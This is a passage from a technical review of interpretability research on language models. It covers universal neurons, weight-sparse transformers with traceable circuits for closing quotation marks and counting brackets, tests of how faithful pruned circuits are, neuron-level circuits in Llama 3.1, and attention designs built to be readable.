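*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more numerous, especially in the deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them raised the loss significantly, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect.

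Gurnee and colleagues found the entropy neurons by examining their weights, without matching activations between training runs. The evidence that these neurons recur comes mainly from the seven models Stolfo and colleagues examined, which differ in architecture, training data and random seed.

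## A head and a few neurons working together in sparsely connected models

Stolfo and colleagues could trace only part of the path that carries the repetition signal to GPT-2 Small's entropy neurons. In an ordinary model, nearly every neuron has a nonzero weight to every coordinate of the residual stream, so there are too many connections to draw. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this problem by training small models in which most weights are exactly zero. In one of these models, two neurons and an attention head work together to close quotation marks, and the whole mechanism can be drawn with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

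### Training with few connections

The OpenAI team trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, the team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

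Sparse connections discourage superposition because a neuron needs 100 weights to detect a feature spread over 100 coordinates of the residual stream, but only one weight if the feature has its own coordinate. Many single coordinates in these models therefore represent something recognisable, and Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels.

To measure how simple the models are inside, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. A node is a neuron, one dimension of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

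For each task, they gave every node an on/off switch and replaced the activations of switched-off nodes with their averages over the training text. They then trained the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues mainly measure size in edges, which favours sparse models because a circuit with the same number of nodes has fewer edges when most weights are zero. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, in models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the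 sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. The model has to carry the type of the opening mark across all the tokens in between. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the mechanism in four steps:

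1. The token embeddings record single and double quotation marks in separate channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for either type and so detects a quotation mark. Neuron 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type.
3. At the end of the string, L10H82 attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The detector supplies the key and the type neuron supplies the value.
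4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

The head uses only one dimension for queries and keys and one for values. Its query q is the same positive number at every closing position, so

output = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij is proportional to exp(q k_j)

with k_j from the detector and v_j from the type neuron. Suppose the opening mark has a score of 8 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. The head then gives the mark 99% of its attention. If the type neuron supplies a value of 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.99 or −0.99, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

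The head and the neurons depend on each other. The neurons combine two separate channels into one signal for where the head attends and another for what it copies, and the head carries the type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task. When they fixed every node outside the circuit at its average value, the model still completed the task almost perfectly. OpenAI reports that deleting the circuit's few edges makes the model fail. They also used activation patching to check their descriptions of the nodes. To test whether the query is constant, they fixed it at one value on all kinds of training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, about a sixth of the increase from a comparable zero ablation.

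The two neurons and the head's two dimensions have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Because the total is small, Gao and colleagues think one might find such a circuit by following the weights, without first choosing a task.

The circuit explains less of the model's behaviour on other text. Throughout the training data, one channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings, an example Gao and colleagues say they picked for its clarity. But the nine edges do not explain the values near zero, because the opening mark stays in the context after the string closes and the head should keep attending to it. The model must have some other way to register the end of a string, perhaps through the remaining 32 edges. The researchers say they are confident in their account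 only for the prompts in the task.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit decides whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". It works in three steps and relies on two heads:

- The embedding of "[" writes to three channels, which a value dimension of L2H125 combines into a detector for opening brackets.
- L2H125 has a query near zero and so attends equally to every token. It writes the average of the detector over the context, which serves as a measure of nesting depth.
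- L4H80 uses this depth as its query and compares the resulting scores with an attention sink, a trained constant that takes up attention like an extra token but supplies no value. When the depth is high enough, the head attends to real tokens and promotes "]]".

The average is the weak point because it depends on the number of opening brackets divided by the length of the text, not on how deeply the list is nested. The table shows a simplified version in which every token's score is 80 times the average and the sink's score is 9.

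| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Attention to real tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | "]" |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | "]]" |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | "]]" (wrong) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.21 | "]" (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of error. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with "]]", and long nested lists made it predict "]". The second error closely tracked the strength of the depth signal and occurred in the full model as well as the pruned circuit. These are unusually good tests because the account predicts specific mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

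The published diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the researchers simplified it by hand. They left out the last MLP and layer 3's attention, which amplifies the depth signal, and rescaled other nodes to compensate. The loss rose by 0.004 nats per token when they removed layer 3's contribution to the depth channel, but by only 0.0007 when they replaced it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's, so the contribution was mostly redundant. The circuit's channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217, so the circuit would be much harder to find from the weights alone.

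A third circuit, which resembles induction, determines whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. The head L4H73, which attends to recent tokens, copies the variable's name to the token that gives the variable its value. When the name appears again later, the head L6H26 uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type from it.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

Pruning can find a small circuit that performs a task even if the original model does not use that circuit. Drori tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. With about 30 nodes, the pruned model was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes, but pruning should not have found any circuit for a behaviour the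 model never learned.

Pruning can also change how a component works. In the full model, one head attended from the last token to the person's name, but in the pruned circuit the head had no queries or keys and attended equally to all tokens. It still worked because its remaining values were large only at names. The pruned quotation circuit could in principle have worked the same way, because its type neuron responds only to quotation marks. An equal average over 21 tokens would have the right sign but be about 20 times weaker.

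The clearest failures came from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned the model on prompts with one male and one female name, where a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On those prompts, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits that met the loss target gave the correct pronoun almost no probability.

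Most of these experiments set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes even for a simple pronoun task. The results also concern the pruning method, not sparse training itself. They are weaker evidence against the quotation and bracket circuits, because there Gao and colleagues used averages, patched individual nodes and, for brackets, predicted errors in the full model.

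Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on a random text. It also swaps a relevant node's values between inputs that the explanation of the circuit treats as equivalent. In early experiments, even the first step alone was much harder to pass than a test that replaces the irrelevant nodes' values with their averages.

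Redundancy is another problem. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 story prompts. On average, these neurons alone reproduced the full model's probability for the next word almost exactly, and removing them typically cut that probability to about 12% of its original value. For some prompts, however, much of the probability remained, so other neurons could support the same word.

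### From sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models directly. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention block and MLP. They trained for accurate translation and for predictions that stayed close to the dense model's when a computation began in one model and finished in the other.

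They then used the bridges to edit the dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change to the dense model, whose probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar edit, which made a line beginning with "return" look as if it began with "while", raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

These edits show that the dense model's predictions depend on a direction that corresponds to the sparse channel, but not that the dense model computes the type with two neurons and moves it with one head, since many circuits could use the same direction. Training the sparse model to match the dense one also makes some correspondence likely.

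The evidence from independently trained models is less clear. The dense models that Gao and colleagues tested also fail on long nested lists, which is consistent with an averaging mechanism but could have other causes. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to predict steps in formal proofs. When they compared groups of connections in a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, the circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. The sets of selected heads overlapped much more when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

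Two models may use the same algorithm even if few of their components overlap, because head numbering is arbitrary in models that start from different random weights. The claim that two models "share a circuit" therefore needs a definition of what has to match.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) suggests that sparsity must also come from training for circuits to become simpler. The study removed weights from an image model after training. The resulting circuits included slightly more of the model's heads and neurons than before, although in one larger model they contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights.

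Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the nonzero weights have simple functions across all kinds of text. They removed one MLP weight at a time and asked a language model to describe where the predictions changed. A description passed if it applied to at most half of all positions, restoring the weight only at those positions recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only at the other positions recovered at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions passed reliably on new text.

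| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so they are the fairest comparison. The gap exists partly because single weights in dense models rarely affect the predictions much, which makes their effects hard to describe. Even in the best sparse model, most nonzero weights had no short description that passed.

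The main obstacle to using sparse models in practice is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and gain little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they do not expect these sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones. They hope to build interpretable models with roughly the ability of GPT-3, or to train sparse counterparts of a large model for narrow behaviours such as deception.

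### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Circuits in ordinary models may already be sparser than many researchers assumed. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, argue that earlier studies measured MLPs at the wrong point. Many studies used the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. When the team used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking neurons, the circuits were as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features and required no auxiliary network.

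The team also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons, selected 23 with informative descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, the team could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital by adjusting one neuron, number 8079 in layer 23.

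These results are hard to compare with those from sparse models because the two studies count different things. The count of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement leaves out the attention heads, which kept working normally. When Arora and colleagues also pruned the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to keep more than 80% of the behaviour. So a dense model can use few neurons for a task but have far too many connections between them to draw.

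Their ranking method also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a head attends. In the quotation circuit, it would give a high score to the neuron that supplies the type of mark but none to the detector, because the detector affects only the head's keys. A trace through neurons can therefore show what information a head carries without showing how the head locates it.

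### Attention made legible by design

Other researchers leave most weights dense and constrain the attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains existing models further so that each token attends to fewer others, while the loss on ordinary text stays at its original level. Afterwards, a few heads and connections do most of the computation for a given task. This simplifies the attention pattern, but the values the heads copy can remain as hard to interpret as before.

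Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes the values instead. His simplest design passes each value through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij σ(W_V x_j)

Each dimension of the value can then serve as a detector that is 1 when a feature is present at a token and 0 when it is absent. Two training penalties push each detector to respond to few contexts and to take values near 0 or 1. In a variant, the detectors combine features explicitly, as in "A and B" or "A but not B".

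In five model designs with 125 million parameters, between 44% and 62% of the value dimensions became selective detectors. The share was highest in the deepest layers, where some detectors responded to abstract concepts or to words for people. The models performed about as well as a conventional one on most measures, although Oskin trained each only once. The simplest design was worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

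In an earlier, failed attempt, Oskin forced each head to write in the directions of vocabulary tokens, so that anyone could read its output as a list of words. The heads learned to promote common words regardless of context, because this was an easy way to lower the loss. Leaving the output matrix W_O unconstrained removed that shortcut.

Oskin also combined the variant with an MLP whose neurons perform similar logical operations. When this model continued "it was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", he could trace the word to a unit that combines a detector for superlatives with one for negation. But the attention values in the model's early layers mostly became constant. Some detectors also still respond to several unrelated things, so knowing which operation a unit performs doesn't guarantee that its meaning is clear.

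The sigmoid also complicates analysis because it sits between W_V and W_O. The two matrices no longer combine into a single W_OV, and the head's output is no longer linear in what it reads, even with a fixed attention pattern. Researchers could read each detector directly, but they would have to adapt the eigenvalue test for copying and the successor score before using them on these heads.
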